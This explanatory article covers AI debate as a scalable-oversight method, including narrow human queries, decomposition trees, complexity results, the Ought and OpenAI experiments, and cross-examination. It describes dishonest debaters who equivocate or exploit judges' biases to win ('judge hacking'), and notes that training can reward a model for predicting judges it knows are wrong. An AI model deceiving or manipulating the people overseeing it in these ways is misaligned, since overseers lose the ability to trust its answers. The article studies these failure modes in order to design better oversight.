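# AI debate protocols that ask the human judge only small, checkable questions

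## Debate between AI systems and the human judge's part in it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train such systems. Training rewards a debater for winning, so if true claims are easier to defend than false ones, it should push both debaters towards the truth. Debate is part of a wider field called scalable oversight, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

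Researchers also use "debate" to describe language models discussing a question in rounds and then voting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from judge-mediated debate, the kind Irving, Christiano and Amodei meant, in which the participants argue before a judge who decides which answer is correct.

### Why people cannot simply grade the work

An AI system can learn a task by imitation if a person can perform it. People can also judge some tasks they can't perform. For example, hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether the robot did one. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks that people can neither perform nor judge without help, because the behaviour is too hard to understand or the answer contains a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

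Length is one obstacle for the human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so a contract is good only if every passage is right. An expert could read a whole contract, but training needs many graded examples, and paying an expert to read each one in full would be far too expensive.

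Expert work can also have flaws that a judge would not find even with more time to read. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and some unwritten requirements. For example, the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising ones, but if it does, a reader of the finished paper may find no sign of it.

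Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), argue that optimisation concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If reviewers penalise the errors they notice, training removes those and leaves the others. They add that an agent's errors may not resemble human mistakes, so a reviewer's experience with colleagues is a poor guide. The argument is based on incentives, not measured error rates, but it applies to any scheme in which a person grades finished work.

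### The 2018 proposal

The 2018 paper describes a zero-sum game in which two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The two debaters can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, as some Go programs do. A second model can learn to predict the judge's decisions so that people need not judge every debate. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

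In the paper's running example, two debaters argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches, prices or the weather in Hawaii. The debate covers only one of many possible lines of argument. Its outcome is evidence about the others only because each debater had a strong incentive to choose the arguments most damaging to the other's case.

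Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. The method also requires debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

In the one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed. They revealed pixels one at a time to a judge, which was a small neural network. With six randomly chosen pixels, the network named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false label in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The result is encouraging about the game, but the experiment involved no people, and a human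 judge can be flattered or confused by prose in ways a digit classifier cannot.

### Two jobs for the person

In the game just described, the person hears both sides and then gives an **overall verdict** on a whole answer or debate. Experimenters still commonly use this arrangement, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that judges bring prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, which a capable debater may learn to exploit. This is called judge hacking.

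Beth Barnes encountered a related problem when she ran practice debates at OpenAI with human debaters. People who knew physics debated physics questions in front of crowdworkers who knew little about it. Barnes told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP that unrestricted text let a dishonest debater evade criticism by pretending that the critic had meant something else, or by claiming to have found a flaw in the critic's own argument. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, even a layperson who reads closely has no basis for deciding which accusation to pursue, although the debaters know which mistake is real. Her group therefore moved away from having one person read the whole transcript. Instead, the judge saw one question, an answer from each debater and a few supporting answers, and chose between the two debaters' answers.

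A **narrow query** is a short, self-contained question with a definite answer, which the judge receives at a fixed point in the protocol. The judge only answers the question, and a fixed procedure then determines the winner from that answer.

The example that will serve throughout comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and writes a plan for reviewing the literature:

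1. Search for studies on caffeine consumption and learning in college students.
2. Keep only the studies that (a) have no clear methodological flaw and (b) are randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks of intervention.
3. Combine the results with a random effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to differ from study to study.
4. Use meta-regression to look for features of the studies that explain why their results differ.

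Alice carries out the plan and records every step, with the text from each study that supports her decision to include or exclude it. Bob reviews the record and may stop the process at any step he believes is wrong. Most of the plan is searching, looking things up and arithmetic. The question in step 2(a), "does this study have a clear methodological flaw?", is for people to answer, because whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement.

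Suppose Alice leaves out a particular study on that ground. The protocol requires her to state how likely a person is to agree, and she puts it at 3/4. If Bob objects, the question about this one study goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. The two jobs look like this when the subject is the same review:

| | Overall verdict | Narrow query |
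|---|---|---|
| What the judge reads | The review, and everything Alice and Bob said about it | One study, and the flaw that Alice alleges in it |
| The question | Which debater is right about caffeine and learning? | Does this study have a clear methodological flaw? |
| Where the question comes from | The researcher's original question | The researcher's criterion, applied to the study that Bob disputes |
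| What the judge needs to know | Trial design, statistics, and how to weigh one argument against another | How to read a single trial critically |
| What the answer settles | The winner, directly | Whether Alice's entry stands; the procedure derives the winner from that |
| What the result takes for granted | That neither debater misled the judge | That Bob would have objected elsewhere if there was an error elsewhere |

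The last row matters most, because a rater's opinion of one study isn't enough to conclude anything about caffeine. Barnes made the same point about her own protocol, saying that a transcript should convince the judge only if the judge assumes the unchallenged answers were correct. Asking a narrow question gives the judge less to do because the protocol relies more on Bob to challenge wrong answers.

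There are three hopes for debate, and the simplest is that it will save the human judge time. In the contract case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to show a rater a small number of sentences that stays the same however long the contract is. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note that human time is typically among the most expensive resources, and count how many bits of a debate's transcript a verifier must inspect to decide the debate correctly. The number of bits is only a proxy for time, since a rater may need an hour to decide whether one trial has a clear flaw.

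The second hope is that small questions will leave less room for rhetoric. Irving and colleagues thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a person into something dangerous. They wanted statements short enough that manipulation would take many of them, giving the opponent time to point it out. A judge who answers one factual question about one study also has no occasion to be impressed by the more fluent debater. But narrow questions only reduce debaters' freedom to select and frame evidence, because someone still chooses the passages the judge reads. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even a correct verdict can leave debaters free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

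Small questions may also make raters agree more often. Two people asked who said the most useful true thing may disagree because they value different things. They have less to disagree about when asked whether a single study meets a stated criterion. This is plausible but needs testing, because *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites an early experiment in which people's judgements of single argument steps varied widely.

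### The oracle, the verifier and the judge

To prove anything about such protocols, theorists must represent the judge mathematically, and they use an **oracle**. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes this as a black-box function, which takes a question and returns an answer without revealing how it got there. In the simplest version, it is a function *O* from strings of bits to a single bit, where *O*(*z*) = 1 means "yes" to question *z*. In a more realistic version, the answer is random. If the question is whether a study has a flaw, and three quarters of the people one might ask would see one, *O* returns 1 with probability 3/4, independently each time it is asked. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgement as a black box of this kind.

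The debaters can consult the oracle too. When Alice consults *O*, she draws on what the model has learned about how people answer such questions. Only the verifier's queries take human time, because an actual person has to answer them, and the theorems are meant to keep those queries few.

In everyday speech "verifier" and "judge" might be the same person, and in the 2018 game they nearly are. In the later protocols they are separate. The **verifier** is the fixed procedure that runs the protocol. In the caffeine review it registers that Bob has objected to the exclusion of a certain study, sends the question to the raters, compares their answers with Alice's 3/4 and announces the result. The **judge** is the human being who answers, and who need not know what the review is about or which debater a "yes" would help. (Zhang and colleagues depart from this division. In their model the human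 is the verifier, who chooses the checks, carries them out and sometimes gets them wrong.)

Two properties define a good protocol. Their names come from the theory of interactive proofs, the branch of computer science that studies how a weak checker can test the claims of a powerful but untrusted party.

**Completeness** means that an honest defender of a true claim wins, whatever the opponent does. Suppose Alice follows the plan faithfully and finds that caffeine helps. Bob objects to one of her exclusions, but about three quarters of the raters see the flaw, as she predicted, so her entry stands and she wins.

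**Soundness** means that a false claim loses, whatever its defender does. Suppose a faithful review would find no benefit, but Alice's review finds one because she discarded a large, careful trial with a disappointing result. She claims the trial is flawed and again puts the chance that a rater would agree at 3/4. Bob objects to that entry, only one rater in ten sees a flaw, and Alice loses. Soundness therefore requires Bob to object to the bad entry, since the verifier does not search for bad entries itself.

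Where answers are random, neither property can hold with certainty, so the definition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses two probabilities, *c* above one half and *s* below it. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least *c* when Alice is honest, and a false one with probability at most *s* when Bob is honest. The honest side has limited computing time, while its opponent may have any amount. A modest gap between *c* and *s* is enough, because one can repeat the protocol and take the majority result. If *c* is 0.6, an honest Alice wins most of 101 independent runs about 98% of the time, but every run that ends in an objection needs fresh answers from people.

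### What "correct" means in these theorems

In both definitions, a "true claim" is about what the plan returns when the oracle supplies the answers, and not directly about caffeine. As Zhang and colleagues put it, the formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. That is reasonable for some tasks. Whether a contract clause is clear to its readers, for example, may depend only on what competent readers say. But a trial can be flawed even if competent readers judge it sound.

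Suppose that in one trial many students in the caffeine group slept badly and dropped out, so the exam results come only from those who tolerated the drug. This biases the comparison. If nearly all raters overlook the bias and answer that the study has no clear flaw, the correct review by the theorem's standard includes the study. The theorem's guarantee still holds, but for a review that should have left the study out. The plan can also be flawed. If final exams are a bad measure of learning, a protocol that enforces the plan will still require reviews to use them.

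The 2018 paper lists its assumption that judges make no errors among the limits of its theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, and leave as an open problem what happens when it answers some queries incorrectly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states as a separate assumption that the full computation, run with real human answers, would be safe. Debate is then a way to reach the result of that computation with less work, so any flaws in the computation carry over to debate.

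If Alice recognises the problem with the dropouts, excludes the study and states a probability of 9/10 that people will agree, Bob can object. The raters will side with him, and Alice will lose the debate even though she was right about the study. Training on such outcomes rewards her for predicting what the judges will say, even when she knows they are wrong.

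## Breaking a question down to pieces a person can check

Bob could object to a single entry in the caffeine review because the researcher's plan was already divided into steps and Alice had recorded each one. Most questions, such as "Is this contract safe to sign?", do not come with steps. Somebody has to break them down, and how they do this determines what a person will eventually have to read.

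A **decomposition** replaces a claim with subclaims whose answers settle it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a research report on climate change interventions. Part of the job is to list the most promising interventions, which requires finding out, among other things, how much it helps to reduce food waste. Each piece should be simpler than the one it came from. Repeated splitting produces a tree with the original question at the top. The **leaves** at the bottom are pieces that nobody breaks down further and that a person can check directly.

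The **aggregator** is the agreed rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into the answer to the claim. For a claim *C* with yes-or-no subclaims *C*₁ to *C*ₖ, it is a function *f* that takes *k* answers and returns a single answer, with 1 meaning yes. The decomposition is valid if *C* is true exactly when *f*(*C*₁, …, *C*ₖ) = 1. A study must meet all four of the researcher's criteria (randomisation, exam results, length and no clear flaw) to enter the caffeine review, so the aggregator for including a study is "all must be true". For excluding one, it is "at least one must be false". Subclaims can also have numerical answers, with addition as the aggregator.

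Wu and colleagues require less than this, since they only want the smaller answers to help a person with the larger task. Debate needs the strict version because the verifier must be able to check mechanically whether Alice's answers to the parts fit her answer to the whole.

### Debate down a tree

Suppose the literature search turned up 40 studies on caffeine, and Alice claims that exactly 12 of them meet the criteria. A recursive debate about this claim could go as follows:

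1. Alice divides the studies into four batches of ten and says how many in each batch qualify: 4, 3, 2 and 3. The verifier confirms that these add up to 12.
2. Bob disputes the third batch.
3. Alice says, for each study in that batch, whether it qualifies. The verifier confirms that she has said yes twice.
4. Bob disputes one of the two.
5. Alice answers the four criteria for that study, and claims that it meets them all.
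6. Bob disputes her answer on methodological flaws and names the flaw he has in mind. The judge reads the study and decides whether it is there.

Forty studies with four criteria each make 160 leaves, and the judge has looked at one of them.

If the true number is 11, at least one of Alice's four batch counts must be false, because they add up to 12, and Bob can dispute that count. Within that batch she must be wrong about at least one study, and for that study she must be wrong about at least one criterion. Her false claim about 40 studies has been reduced to a false claim about whether one study meets one criterion, which a person can check. If 12 is correct, Alice can answer truthfully at every level, and whichever answers Bob disputes, the final claim he reaches will be true.

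Barnes described this to Filan as one debater having a tree of reasons in its head while the other moves down it, looking for a flawed leaf. The number of rounds depends on the tree's depth, so it grows more slowly than the number of leaves. If every claim splits into ten, six rounds are enough to reach any one of a million leaves.

Bob must be able to tell which of Alice's answers is false, but in some arguments neither debater can. The subclaims must also together imply the conclusion, or they could all be true while the conclusion is false.

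### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require, to work out how hard a question such a debate could settle. They replaced the human judge with a program *H* that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". *H* must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length.

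If *H* answers questions unaided, it can handle the class P, the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. If an AI system may first offer *H* something to check, such as a completed timetable that is supposed to satisfy a list of constraints, *H* can handle the class NP. In a debate Bob also gets to reply. Alice wins if she can make a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* that Bob could give, *H* accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" for Alice or "for every" for Bob, written ∃ and ∀:

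| Turns before *H* decides | The answer to question *q* is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number *n* | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | The same, with more turns | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem in the 2018 paper is that every such problem has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of the kind in the last row. Alice fills in the ∃ variables and Bob the ∀ variables. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning choice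 at every turn, and if it is false, Bob does. Go has the same structure. Two strong players can settle which side wins from a given position by playing it out, and a novice can count the score at the end.

A long running time is no obstacle to recursive debate. A computer with *S* bits of memory can hold only 2^*S* different memory contents, and it loops forever if it returns to exactly the same state. Any computation that finishes therefore has at most roughly 2^*S* steps. Debaters who halve the disputed stretch each round need only about *S* rounds to reach a single step.

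Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers in which the judge only has to do some addition and test one number. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes 12–15. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob disputes 14–15. She must now say which of these two numbers is prime. She says 15, and the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5.

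The same debate about all the numbers up to 2³⁰⁰ would take 300 rounds, but no real Alice could work out the honest answer. There are more such numbers than atoms in the observable universe, and even the best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes among them would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. The theorem assumes that debaters play optimally, however much computation that takes, and the 2018 paper presents these results only as analogies. The results show that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, but they don't show whether any actual system could play the honest side.

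### Halving a computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same halving in a protocol that an honest debater can afford. The claim in dispute is that a program *M*, run on some input, answers "yes" after *T* steps. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the program partway through, with everything in its memory and its current position. In each round Alice states the configuration at the midpoint of the disputed stretch. Bob says whether she is wrong about the first half, from the starting configuration to the midpoint, or the second, from the midpoint to the end. The debate continues in the half that he disputes. (The printed protocol has the two halves the wrong way round at this point, but the proof works only if the debaters enter the disputed one.)

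Take a computation of 1,048,576 steps, which is 2²⁰, and suppose Alice's only error is at step 700,000:

- Her configuration after 524,288 steps is correct, so Bob disputes the second half.
- The next midpoint is step 786,432. Her configuration there is wrong because the error has already happened, and Bob disputes the half before it.
- At step 655,360 she is right again. Bob disputes the later half, which leaves 131,072 steps.

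After 20 halvings, only step 700,000 is left. The verifier takes the configuration just before it, runs *M* for one step, and sees that the result differs from Alice's.

Alice can switch to a different error. She could give a false midpoint at step 524,288 to keep Bob away from step 700,000, but then the first half would start from a true configuration and end at a false one. Whatever midpoint she gives, at least one half must contain an incorrect step.

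Theorem 5.1 in the paper gives the running times. An honest Alice runs the program once. An honest Bob reruns the disputed stretch in every round, and since each stretch is half as long as the last, he runs just under 2.1 million steps in the example. For a program that takes *T* steps and uses *S* units of memory, the debaters' time is of order *T* log *T*, and the verifier's is of order *S* log *T*. A person is needed only if the last step is a query to the oracle rather than ordinary computation, and then answers only that one narrow query. A computation of about a billion steps would need 30 halvings and at most one human answer.

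Each configuration must contain everything the remaining steps will use, which in the caffeine review means the accepted studies, the figures taken from them and the current place in the plan. The verifier has to look at every configuration Alice states, so a review that needs more memory gives the verifier more to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this in another protocol, where Alice hands over the full transcript and Bob points to the mistake. The halving argument also assumes a deterministic program. If three quarters of raters would see a flaw in a study, two honest runs of the same review can reach different configurations at the midpoint, so a difference between Alice's configuration and Bob's would not prove that Alice had made a mistake.

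### What makes a leaf checkable

A verifier can clearly check a last step that is an addition or a primality test. A leaf that goes to a person has to meet further conditions. It should be short enough to read carefully and understandable without the rest of the argument. It should also have a definite answer that different raters agree on.

The judge also needs to see the evidence. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Irving and colleagues consider a question about a ten-gigapixel image of the sky, which is too large for anyone to take in, and let the debaters reveal small regions of it. This works only if the debaters cannot fake what they reveal.

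Three cases show how hard these conditions are to meet together:

| Possible leaf | Short? | Clear without the rest? | Definite answer? | Would raters agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this trial have a clear methodological flaw? | Yes, if a debater names the flaw and the passage | Mostly, for a trained reader | No, since "clear" is a matter of degree | Only in part |
| Is this contract clause fair? | Yes | No | Only once someone has fixed a standard | Unlikely |
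| Is this review more lenient towards studies that favour caffeine? | No | No | Only with an agreed measure of leniency | Unlikely without one |

The trial is the easiest of the three. The claim "This trial has no flaw" covers the whole report, but a debater who disputes it can name one flaw, so the judge reads one page instead of thirty. Alice could split the question further and ask whether the researchers assigned students at random, or what share of each group dropped out. Those questions have definite answers, but someone must still decide how much dropout is too much, which moves the hard judgement into the aggregator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice predict the share of raters who see the flaw. This requires only that the share be stable, but many people must answer the same question.

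The contract clause is shorter than the trial report but harder to judge. Suppose it allows a supplier to end the agreement on thirty days' notice. It may look harsh until the reader learns that clause 14 gives the customer the same right, or that the price is low because of the termination clause. Bob can attach clause 14, Alice may reply with another clause, and the judge can end up with much of the contract to read. A better leaf question would be about the clause's effect rather than its fairness, such as whether the supplier may leave without finishing work that the customer has paid for. A lawyer can answer that from a few passages. The people who design the decomposition would still have to decide beforehand whether a contract with that effect is fair, which is a matter of opinion.

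Splitting a document into pieces can hide a pattern that runs across it. Suppose Alice was slightly too lenient with each of the 20 studies that favour caffeine. The obvious way to split the question is to ask 20 raters about one study each and count how many say she was too lenient. If each lapse is small enough to look like reasonable discretion, all 20 say no and the count is zero. A rater who had the whole review, and compared her treatment of these studies with her treatment of the others, might see the bias. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no would preserve more evidence of the bias, but only if raters can detect such small lapses.

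Barnes gave Filan an example in which the evidence lies outside the argument. A model may reach a conclusion because a rule of thumb worked on all of its training data. She saw no obvious way to check within a debate that the rule had worked, except by going through that data, which nobody could do every time a debater made such a claim.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The research organisation Ought (2018) studied factored cognition, its term for dividing a mental task among people who each see only a small part of it. By July 2018 it had run only informal tests, in which one person used Ought's software to do the whole breakdown and so still remembered the main question while answering each part. Ought wanted tests with several people to learn how much harder the task becomes when nobody can keep the main question in mind while answering the parts.

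Ought (2020) then tested isolated judges on arguments about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built a small tree of subclaims to support it, each with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judges read a subclaim with its quotations, and others read the main claim and had to assume that its subclaims were true.

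A tree passed only if every step in it was valid. Ought analysed 49 trees, which averaged about four steps in their full version, and collected 2,722 judgements. It also showed judges a version with quotations but no subclaims, and another with only the claim.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
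| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The full tree, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The top two rows also include two trees for which Ought had too few judgements of the full version.)

People who had not read the review could therefore recognise some bad arguments from fragments of a few hundred characters. There is only weak evidence that splitting into subclaims helped, because the difference between the last two rows is small and judges of the full trees sometimes had more text to read. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on how Ought combined their estimates, and Ought chose the settings for this after seeing the data. In the last row, a tree passed only if practically the most sceptical judge of every step gave it a chance above 23%. A more natural rule, which used a threshold of 50% and ignored the lowest quarter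 of estimates, was 59% accurate.

Ought also examined nine false claims that its judges had accepted. In eight of them, the judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None established that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals and no quotation could show that evidence was missing. This error looks avoidable in a debate where Bob can write his own sentence.

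Splitting the question caused other losses. One claim described a film's activists as high-school students, and its supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The review made it clear that they were older, but through remarks scattered over several thousand characters, and the rebuttal was limited to 200 characters. Half of the true claims that failed had ambiguous or indirect evidence. One reviewer conveyed admiration for a film through a whole paragraph about the petty cruelties its heroine endures, without stating it in any one sentence.

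Ought's staff chose claims that suited small trees and wrote the trees themselves. The judges also evaluated every step, whereas in a debate Bob would have selected one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how well people judge the small questions at the leaves than about how well debate works.

### OpenAI's book summaries

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used decomposition to summarise whole novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages of around 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. A model based on GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passage summaries and 20 summaries at the next level up. People trained the model by writing summaries of individual pieces or choosing the better of two.

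Splitting books into passages saved people a lot of time. Reading a passage took a person about two and a half minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another one and a half. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and summarising it took another hour. The books also had to be split for the model, because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once. Current models can process a whole novel at once, but reading one still takes a person just as long.

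For the final test, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data, and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse. Many read like a list of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

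Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. At each level, people had judged a summary only against the text directly beneath it, which was the book itself at the lowest level and other summaries above that. If a lower summary had confused two characters, a higher one that repeated the confusion would count as accurate. People also agreed less about which summary was better when the text they worked from was less coherent. Wu and colleagues would have liked them to consult the original book where necessary, but the models' short context and the extra complexity ruled this out.

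Some information was lost at the first level. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of something 300 pages later, and a person who sees only one passage has no reason to keep it. Love or resentment may build up through hints that are each too slight for a chapter summary, even though together they are a main theme of the book. This is the same kind of loss as in the lenient review, but here people actually tried the method.

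The splitting also produced outright mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. Wu and colleagues point out that a person can trace an isolated fact in a summary back down the tree to the original text, and Bob could find the source of the false proposal the same way. But a judge who reads only that passage may well think of marriage too, so to win, Bob would also need to show the judge the lines about the dance.

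## Cross-examination and the check of a single disputed place

A debater can escape a check on one small piece of an argument by changing what the piece means. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how this happened in the physics debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They wanted judges to pick the right answer to a tricky physics question more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters had less room to change the subject when each round was about a single claim from the round before, but they could still exploit vague wording.

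### Claims that mean two things

Suppose Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this with two subclaims: there are three primes up to 5, and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the count between 5 and 10, Alice says that "between" includes 5, and names 5 and 7. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she says that "between" excludes 5, so the ranges do not overlap. Each reply sounds fine on its own, but the two rely on contradictory meanings of "between".

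The physics debates produced harder cases. One question concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The water level actually stays the same. If the ice weighs 1 kg, the iceberg displaces 1,000 cm³ of water, of which the air bubble might at first account for 150 cm³. After water replaces the air, the iceberg sinks until the ice alone displaces 1,000 cm³, so the total displacement is unchanged.

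| What "the iceberg's displacement" means | Before | After | "It increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice below the waterline | 850 cm³ | 1,000 cm³ | True | Does not follow |
| The ice and air below the waterline | 1,000 cm³ | 1,000 cm³ | False | Would follow |

If Bob attacks the claim that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice. If he attacks the inference, she says she meant everything below the waterline.

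Bob can ask for a definition before he chooses his target, but that uses up the judge's reading time, and one answer may not be enough. Barnes and colleagues found several further meanings of the same phrase, depending on the definition of weight and whether displaced air counts. Their debaters had 250 characters for an argument, and the judge can't simply penalise vagueness when an honest debater with so little space will be vague too. Bob can also point out that Alice used the word differently earlier, but judges found this hard to follow and it didn't reliably work.

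Protocols built on narrow queries are especially exposed to this problem, because the judge sees a sentence without the ones that fix its meaning.

### Asking a copy that has not heard the objection

In **cross-examination**, Bob questions a copy of Alice as she was when she wrote the disputed words. The copy has not seen anything that happened afterwards, so it cannot choose the meaning that best answers Bob's objection. The OpenAI rules limited each question and answer to 200 characters. Bob could ask roughly ten questions and quote any exchange in his argument. The questioning took place outside the debate, so the judge spent time only on the exchanges Bob quoted.

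For the iceberg, Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or of the ice alone. What he does next depends on the answer:

- If the copies usually say "the ice alone", Bob attacks the inference. More ice under the water does not raise the level if the total volume under the water stays the same.
- If they usually say "ice and air", he attacks the claim that the displacement increases, since the air escapes instead of sinking.
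- If they refuse to choose, he rewords the question to meet their complaint. If they still refuse, he quotes the refusals as evidence of evasion.

Should Alice later switch meanings, Bob already has her earlier answer to show the judge.

At the end, the judge sees one claim, the objection to it and a short argument for each, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it. The judge may consult earlier rounds. The instructions tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a claim that both accept counts as true, and a debater caught lying should lose. Spotting a lie is often easier than weighing two whole arguments. The judge's question is still less self-contained than "does this study have a clear methodological flaw?", because the judge may have to read back to learn what its terms mean.

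Letting Bob choose which answer to quote helps him expose a lie, but it also helps him make an honest Alice look wrong. If each copy of Alice has at least an even chance of contradicting a lie, ten questions will yield a contradiction more than 99.9% of the time. But if an honest Alice words one answer in twenty badly, a dishonest Bob who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote. Showing the judge all ten answers would reveal that the bad one was unusual, but would give the judge more to read.

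### Objections from readers

Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes for human debaters. One was that whenever an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters would go back to the earlier round, have the other debater commit to a meaning, and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could go back forever. Another was to give each debater a partner who waits outside. If Bob suspects that Alice has tailored her answer, Alice's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed words and answers the same question. Bob's partner then reads everything and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins the debate.

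The group had not tried the version with partners, and a reader of the post found what they called a fatal flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should make a challenge even if it suspects nothing. The reader suggested yes-or-no questions instead, where a team loses immediately if its two members answer differently, but admitted that Bob could then ask something so obscure that even an honest pair would disagree. Somebody else noticed that partners could agree always to say "yes". Someone replied that Bob could word his question so that "yes" helped his own case.

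Another comment was about Barnes and colleagues' assumption that Bob can predict what Alice's copies will say because he is a copy of the same system. The commenter objected that two copies given different puzzles would work separately and learn little about each other's puzzles. A reply suggested building both debaters on one shared network, so that they share its intermediate calculations as well as its learned weights. The reply's writer was unsure about this detail, but considered it a smaller uncertainty than whether debate would work at all.

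Cross-examination also can't clarify a vague question from the person who started the debate. One commenter's example was "Are viruses alive?", which may have no right answer until somebody decides what "alive" means. Copies of Alice can reveal what Alice means by the word, but the person asking may not have decided what they mean by it. A member of the OpenAI team was fairly comfortable defining a debater's question by how a copy of that debater would explain it, but less sure how to define the question that starts the debate.

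### A whole transcript and one disputed entry

A debater that is a language model is easy to copy. In the doubly-efficient debate paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running the same model several times, or removing the debate's earlier messages from its context before questioning it. Their formal definition lets Alice, Bob and the verifier question independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. The verifier can also look up selected parts of the debate instead of reading all of it.

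The protocol is shorter than the halving protocol. The claim is again that a program *M* answers "yes" after *T* steps.

1. Alice writes out the full transcript of the computation, with one entry for each step.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries that it depends on.
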